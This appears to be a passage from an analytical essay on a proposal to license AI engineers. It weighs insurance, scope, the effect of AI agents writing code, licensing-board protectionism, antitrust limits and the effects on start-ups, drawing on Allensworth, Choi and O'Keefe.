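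Insurance would protect the engineer's savings but could not restore a lost licence. Sharma relies on the fear of losing it to make engineers careful. If an executive insisted on an early release, the company might pay a higher premium, while the engineer who gave in could lose a career. Her reply therefore does not fully answer the complaint that engineers would become scapegoats. A tribunal could lessen the problem by considering proof of management pressure when setting a penalty, but it could punish the manager only if the manager also held a licence. Contractors would be worse off than employees, since a company that hired them to avoid liability would be unlikely to insure them.

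Insurers might also influence the standards. Sharma says insurance "hijack[ed]" the standard of care in medicine after doctors had lost favour with the public and the courts. She wants the federal government to keep insurers from pressing AI engineers to lower their standards for economic reasons, but doesn't say how.

### Other places to draw the line

Some of these difficulties come from treating everyone who builds commercial AI as one group. In an undated position statement that does not mention Sharma, NSPE instead bases the licensing requirement on risk. NSPE says that people whose AI work directly affects public safety should meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers, whether they design, develop, deploy or oversee the system.

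This would settle the case of the motor-control filter fairly well, because a board could ask what the motor drives. It would also cover a hospital employee who deployed a free Covid-19 tool on patients, even if the researchers who built it were exempt. But it would probably leave out the system for screening job applicants, which can harm people without endangering their safety. Sharma wants engineers to refuse to build hiring algorithms that are supposed to read an applicant's personality, because she thinks such algorithms don't work. The society's boundary is easier to apply than hers partly because it excludes harms like these.

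Adrian Gropper, another commenter on Schneier on Security, would license people who apply AI for individual clients. He liked Sharma's paper but said the Hippocratic Oath "was not meant for corporate employees". Doctors use drug companies' products on behalf of particular patients. By that comparison, an engineer who builds a model for sale looks more like a chemist at a drug company, who needs no medical licence because regulators examine the drug. Sharma's analogy with engineers who seal building designs is stronger here than her analogy with doctors, because building engineers and AI engineers both design things that strangers will use.

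In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, health policy scholars Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra argued for licensing the AI product. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarizes their argument without mentioning Sharma. Existing rules for medical software work best for a narrow tool from a single manufacturer. A generative system may combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins, so no one is clearly accountable.

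Under their scheme, a clinical AI system would take the equivalent of board examinations and then complete a supervised pilot, like a medical residency. Its licence would specify what it could do, for which patients, and with how much independence. Each hospital would vet the system again before using it and could switch it off. A digital licensing board could demand fixes or suspend the licence, and the system would repeat its tests every year.

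This would have a good chance of catching the triage tool that a company had tested at only one city hospital, because both the licence and the rural hospital's own review would cover which patients the tool suited. The rules on liability are less satisfying. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk functions, and developers would become liable as a system took on more independence in lower-risk work. Triage is plainly high-risk, so the hospital would pay for the patient's injury, and the engineer who skipped three weeks of testing might face no consequences. Sharma would want that engineer brought before a tribunal. Rittenberg (2025), an editor at the journal, favoured licensing medical AI but was unsure how far anyone could assemble the expertise to do it.

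### When AI agents write the code

By late 2026, AI agents write much of the code at the leading laboratories. Neither Sharma's article nor Choi's essay discusses this, so its implications for licensing can only be inferred.

A definition based on tasks would be much harder to use if AI agents did the engineering. Suppose a hospital manager with no technical training asks an agent to adapt a model for triage, and the agent chooses the data, trains the model and tests it. Either the manager has practised AI engineering without a licence, or nobody has practised it at all. A board could avoid this problem by requiring a licence for the decision to put a system into use. Sharma's seal already works roughly this way, and this approach would probably work better than a list of tasks.

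The signer's job would become harder, though. Human colleagues can explain their choices, and some would have licences that they could lose. Sharma also counts on them to report bad work to the board, and a team made up mostly of agents would have fewer people to do that. Agents can keep detailed records, which would help with the documentation she wants, but one engineer could not read them all.

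The engineer also could not easily blame the agent. Choi gives little weight to the argument that an AI model's unpredictability relieves its developer of responsibility, because the developer chose to release a volatile system without proper controls. He is writing about harm done by a finished product, but a court could reason the same way about an engineer who approved an agent's work after too little checking. Under a customary-care standard, the engineer's liability would then depend on how much checking other engineers normally did.

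## Would licensing protect the public or the profession?

A board that licensed AI engineers would need to tell good engineering from bad. AI engineers are best able to do that, but they would also gain from keeping newcomers out. In the Sapientia interview, Sharma called this the "third and biggest critique" of her proposal. She said professionals on a licensing board have an incentive to promote scarcity so that they can charge more and keep work for themselves. She calls this danger professional protectionism, in which a profession uses its own rules to limit competition or shield its members.

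Every course, examination or year of supervised work that a board requires reduces the number of people who qualify. Existing licence holders then face fewer rivals and can charge more, often without meeting the new requirement themselves. The board may also define the profession's work broadly enough to include tasks that other people do more cheaply. Each customer pays only a little extra, so few people outside the profession bother to object.

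### How licensing boards behave

The research on this question is about licensing in general, and none of it is about AI engineers. Much of it is by Rebecca Haw Allensworth of Vanderbilt Law School, who published her earlier work as Rebecca Haw.

In *Cartels by Another Name*, Edlin and Haw (2014) argue that many licensing boards behave like cartels. They report that licensing raises wages by 18 per cent, and they cite an estimate that it costs American consumers $116 billion to $139 billion a year. They call its effect on quality "equivocal". States require, on average, ten times as many days of training for cosmetologists as for emergency medical technicians. Some states also require nurse practitioners to work under a physician's supervision, although studies have found that the two provide equivalent care where their work overlaps.

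The billions are money transferred from customers to practitioners, so they are not entirely a loss to society, and the wage figure is an average over very different jobs. If licensing raised the salary of an engineer whose product went to a thousand hospitals, each hospital would pay only slightly more. Customers would probably lose more if a licensing board kept a competing product off the market.

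In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) read the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards and found that 1,515 of them, or 85 per cent, must have a majority of members who practise an occupation the board regulates. She then read minutes from more than eighty boards and found that practitioners had even more control than the statutes suggested. Seats for outsiders stayed empty for years, and the outsiders who held seats often missed meetings. Some statutes barred them from voting on entrance examinations. In Texas, the first state to license software engineers, the law did not give engineers a majority on the engineering board, but they filled every seat on its licensing committee.

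Sharma cites both articles, but she quotes scholars who complain that critics of licensing generalize from "horror stories". That complaint doesn't apply to Allensworth's count, which covers every state board. But the count shows only who controlled the boards, not how they used that control.

Allensworth's book *The Licensing Racket* (2025) is the better source on how licensing boards handle misconduct. She spent four years following boards in Tennessee and interviewed more than 180 people. She told Freakonomics Radio that at the first meeting she attended, the medical board gave a licence back to a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. The members spent most of the hearing discussing how to require a chaperone without alerting future patients. Later, after federal agents arrested about thirty Tennessee professionals for dealing opioids, she watched the boards hold meeting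 after meeting before taking up their cases.

Stories from one state can't show how often such things happen, but they help explain why. Allensworth avoids the word "corruption", because nobody on the board knew the doctor or stood to gain from his return. Most members were physicians, and she thinks they saw someone who had started out much as they had and deserved a second chance. The boards also pay their investigators out of licence fees, which their doctor members want to keep low. Honest AI engineers on a licensing board might be lenient out of similar sympathy, since many will have released something too early themselves.

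Allensworth supports licensing some occupations. Her publisher's summary says she would abolish some licences and reform others, and she told Freakonomics Radio that medicine, nursing and law do need something like a board, "only what we have is terrible". Edlin and Haw also accept that some licensing improves safety enough to justify its cost. If Sharma is right that AI engineering is dangerous and that customers can't judge it, she and these critics disagree mostly about how to design the board.

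### Closed shops and voluntary certificates

Readers of Schneier on Security made the same objection more bluntly. Clive Robinson wrote that licensing "automatically creates a 'closed shop'", which brings high prices, lazy development and "indentured service" for practitioners. Robinson said that in accountancy, junior staff do the work while the partners who sign it take most of the fees. "JonKnowsNothing" pointed to South Korea, where doctors and medical professors were protesting against a government plan to admit 2,000 more medical students a year.

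Others defended licences. Steve wrote sarcastically, "Yeah, anyone should be allowed to practice medicine or civil engineering." "Winter" compared AI licences to driving licences, which shut out few people who are fit to drive. But motorists don't run the licensing office or earn more when someone else fails the test, so Winter's example supports licensing by officials better than licensing by a board of practitioners.

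The commenter Belkin preferred voluntary certification by private bodies. Anyone could still do the work, but only people who met the certifier's conditions could call themselves certified. This would remove most of the danger that engineers would use licensing to shut out competitors, and a careful hospital could insist on certified engineers. It would do little for a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects, because the applicant has no say in who builds the algorithm. And if a certified engineer refused to skip a safety check, the company could give the job to someone without a certificate. Certification would therefore be a poor substitute for Sharma's plan, which aims to protect third parties and strengthen engineers against their employers.

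### The dangers Sharma concedes

Sharma developed her answer between 2023 and 2025. In the 2023 essay, she described a licensing body "composed of AI engineers" and mentioned "protectionary barriers to the profession" only in the closing sentence, without proposing a remedy. In the 2024 interview, she suggested either giving half the seats to people from other disciplines or forbidding members to practise while they served. In the 2025 article, she devoted a section to the problem, describing three dangers, all with examples from medicine.

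One risk of licensing is that standards may fall. Sharma writes that doctors let state legislatures take control of medical standards rather than leave them to insurers. Legislatures wrote practice guidelines into statutes, where they went out of date and patients could not challenge them in court. The legislatures also capped damages. To avoid this, Sharma proposes that the AI profession enforce demanding standards, so that the public has less reason to turn against it, and that the federal government refuse any request to put those standards into statute.

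Boards may also fail to enforce their standards. Sharma quotes descriptions of state medical boards as "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded" and of professional discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". She would give a federal board ample money, open its disciplinary process to the public, and appoint lay members with a particular interest in enforcement. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could enforce the standards.

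The remaining danger is that the profession would restrict entry to limit competition. To prevent this, Sharma relies on antitrust law, closer government supervision, and a board with "as many non-practicing AI engineers as practicing ones". That wording is weaker than her suggestion in the interview, because a retired engineer or a university researcher could fill a non-practising seat, and either might share the profession's outlook. In the article, she also asks for lay members but doesn't say how many.

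### Would the safeguards work?

Allensworth published evidence on several of these ideas before Sharma proposed them. North Dakota law reserved half the seats on the state's physical therapy board for outsiders, yet therapists had a majority at all five of the latest meetings she checked, because outsiders stayed away. A statute can fix this fairly easily by forbidding the board to decide anything when practitioners make up more than half of the members present.

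Finding useful outsiders is harder. The public members of the Texas acupuncture board were an interior designer, a retired schoolteacher and the president of a construction company, and none claimed experience representing consumers. Allensworth recommends appointing economists, experienced consumer advocates or government staff, and paying them more if necessary. Even they might defer to the engineers on an AI board, since people on mixed boards tend to defer to members who seem to know more, and the gap in knowledge could be very wide.

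Allensworth also gives a reason to doubt Sharma's other suggestion, that members stop practising while they serve. A member who can easily get the licence back afterwards only has to wait to benefit from reduced competition. Allensworth would count people as retired only if they had permanently given up their licences.

Publishing disciplinary records is cheap and probably worthwhile whatever else the board does. According to Harvard Law School's *The Fallen Professional*, an extract from Allensworth's book, people in Tennessee can look up discipline against doctors and lawyers on state websites, but not against accountants or estate agents. A public record can warn patients who have a choice of doctor, but disciplined doctors may move on to patients who have none. Allensworth told Freakonomics Radio that 80 per cent of the doctors working in Louisiana's prisons had a history of major discipline.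 Disciplined AI engineers might similarly end up building systems for prisons or welfare offices.

The antitrust safeguard may not apply to the board Sharma proposes. Sharma relies on *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 against a board of dentists that had tried to drive out other providers of teeth whitening. The Court held that a state board controlled by practitioners is immune from antitrust suits only if the state actively supervises it. Sharma's board, however, would be federal. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the Postal Service because it was part of the federal government. A federal licensing board might well be exempt for the same reason, unless Congress wrote antitrust liability into the law that created it.

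### Relying on the government

Nearly all these safeguards depend on a government that Sharma says lacks expertise, moves slowly and is open to capture by industry. Officials would have to fund the board, choose its outside members, supervise it, resist lobbying for weak statutory standards, and perhaps enforce the standards themselves.

Sharma's complaint about government's lack of expertise is compatible with most of her safeguards. She says that government cannot solve the problem on its own, and funding a board or publishing its decisions takes much less expertise than writing rules for training a model. Even an FTC lawyer who had to prove that an engineer broke a standard could call expert witnesses.

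Sharma's complaint about capture is hard to reconcile with a licensing board. Companies that can weaken an AI statute can also lobby over a board's budget and appointments. The practising engineers on the board would mostly work for those companies, and many would own their shares. As employers, the companies would want plenty of licensed engineers, which might keep the board from making licences too scarce. But both the companies and their engineers could gain from standards that only a large firm could afford to meet.

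Allensworth would go further than Sharma and give more power to full-time state employees. "I want the bureaucrats doing this," she told Freakonomics Radio, after seeing boards overrule staff who knew better. She believes boards overvalue knowledge of the profession and undervalue knowledge of regulation. Officials could decide cases after hearing from engineers. This would reduce the danger of protectionism, but engineers would lose much of the self-government that Sharma expects to win their cooperation.

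### Who could still build AI?

In his Lawfare essay, which doesn't discuss Sharma, Choi writes that licensing is an effective way to screen out people without credentials, including careless amateurs who put together shoddy or malicious models. But it would also shrink the labour pool, which raises concerns about global competition in AI. To make admission easier for people already in the workforce, he suggests some form of diploma privilege, which in law lets graduates of approved schools practise without taking the bar examination.

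Exempting established engineers from the licensing test would prevent a sudden shortage, but it would also license many of the people whose training Sharma considers inadequate. Only newcomers would have to pass the test, and professions often begin to shut out competitors this way. It would be fairer to give established engineers a temporary licence that lapsed unless they completed courses in safety and ethics, which would still let them keep working.

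Sharma distinguishes discovery from commercialization in answering the charge that licensing would chill innovation. She agreed in the Sapientia interview that medicine draws the same distinction, since drug companies may research all kinds of things but may not sell whatever they want. She said she would be "very much okay" with fewer "snake oil products" reaching the public.

Licensing might delay good AI products as well as worthless ones, because an unlicensed engineer may build something useful. Sharma describes an AI system approved in Britain that diagnoses eight common mental disorders with 93 per cent accuracy, and says such tools can get patients care faster. Delaying such a tool by a year would hurt those patients even if research went on as before. The case for accepting fewer products therefore depends on whether the board's standards stop mostly bad ones.

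Existing licensing boards give some reason to worry. The Texas medical board required doctors to meet patients in person before treating them, and Allensworth reports that a telemedicine company sued because the rule kept it from offering cheap care in remote areas. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), she says that boards are slow to accept technology because their members don't understand the effects of regulation. Sharma's customary care standard would protect engineers who follow a respectable minority view, unless the board had already banned their method.

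### Start-ups and incumbents

Sharma prefers licensing engineers to licensing companies, partly because an engineer could take the licence to a new firm and show it to investors and customers.

A licence that belongs to the engineer is better for a start-up than one that stays with a former employer. But a founder also has to hire licensed staff, and if licences are scarce, large companies can outbid smaller ones. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, so the founder would have to pay for every licensed engineer's. A licence also would not provide the computing power that advanced models need, and Sharma says in the 2023 essay that only a handful of companies have the resources to develop them.

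Allensworth told Marketplace about Edge AI, a Tennessee start-up whose founder sold schools and hospitals a system that recognized the faces of people they wanted to keep out. The state board for alarm installers decided this was close enough to installing alarms to require a licence. By the founder's account, the months needed to get one allowed competitors to catch up and effectively ended the business. There were good reasons to regulate facial recognition in schools, but an alarm installer's licence had little to do with them.

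Sharma is right that a costly licence for companies can entrench large ones. But legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, and the FRONTIER Act already bases its duties on a developer's size. A personal licence would normally apply to both a founder working alone and an engineer at Google, so whether Sharma's plan helped start-ups would depend on how cheap and quick the licence was to get.

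### Could engineers refuse together?

A profession may sometimes restrict supply for the public's sake. In the Sapientia interview, Sharma imagined AI engineers refusing as a profession to build facial recognition for the police because they considered the science too inaccurate. But antitrust law usually treats an agreement among competitors not to make a product as illegal in itself, whatever their reasons.

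Two years before Sharma's proposal, O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, looked for a way the AI industry could regulate itself without violating antitrust law. Courts sometimes judge a profession's ethical rules under the "rule of reason", which weighs a restraint's benefits to competition against its harms. O'Keefe concludes that a ban on building unsafe AI might qualify for this treatment if a professional body issued it, if it did not directly affect prices or output, and if it corrected a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge what they were buying. O'Keefe calls this an arguable case for more lenient review and does not predict that the engineers would win.

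Safety alone would not justify limiting competition among AI engineers under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court answered that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal" of the antitrust statute.

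O'Keefe writes that the benefits must also go to consumers, and that protecting third parties doesn't count. This is a serious problem for Sharma's example, because the customers for facial recognition are the police and the people it misidentifies are third parties. Engineers could argue that police departments can't tell how inaccurate the systems are, but Sharma notes that some of these tools already carry warnings against police use. If a department has read the warning and still wants the system, it is hard to say that the engineers' refusal corrects its ignorance. In 1986 the Court rejected a similar argument from dentists who withheld X-rays from insurers and claimed to be protecting patients' care.

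O'Keefe's most hopeful precedent is *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, in which a federal appeals court held in 1983 that doctors' refusal to work with chiropractors should be judged under the rule of reason, because the doctors said they were defending scientific medicine. But the association lost under that rule in 1987, and the appeals court upheld the judgment in 1990.

O'Keefe was considering an agreement within a professional body. Sharma's federal board could impose the same ban by regulation, which would probably be much safer from an antitrust suit if Congress had authorized it. But the immunity that protected a ban on police facial recognition could also protect the board when it shut out a cheaper competitor. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the board restrict unsafe products while leaving decisions about who may enter the profession open to antitrust challenge.
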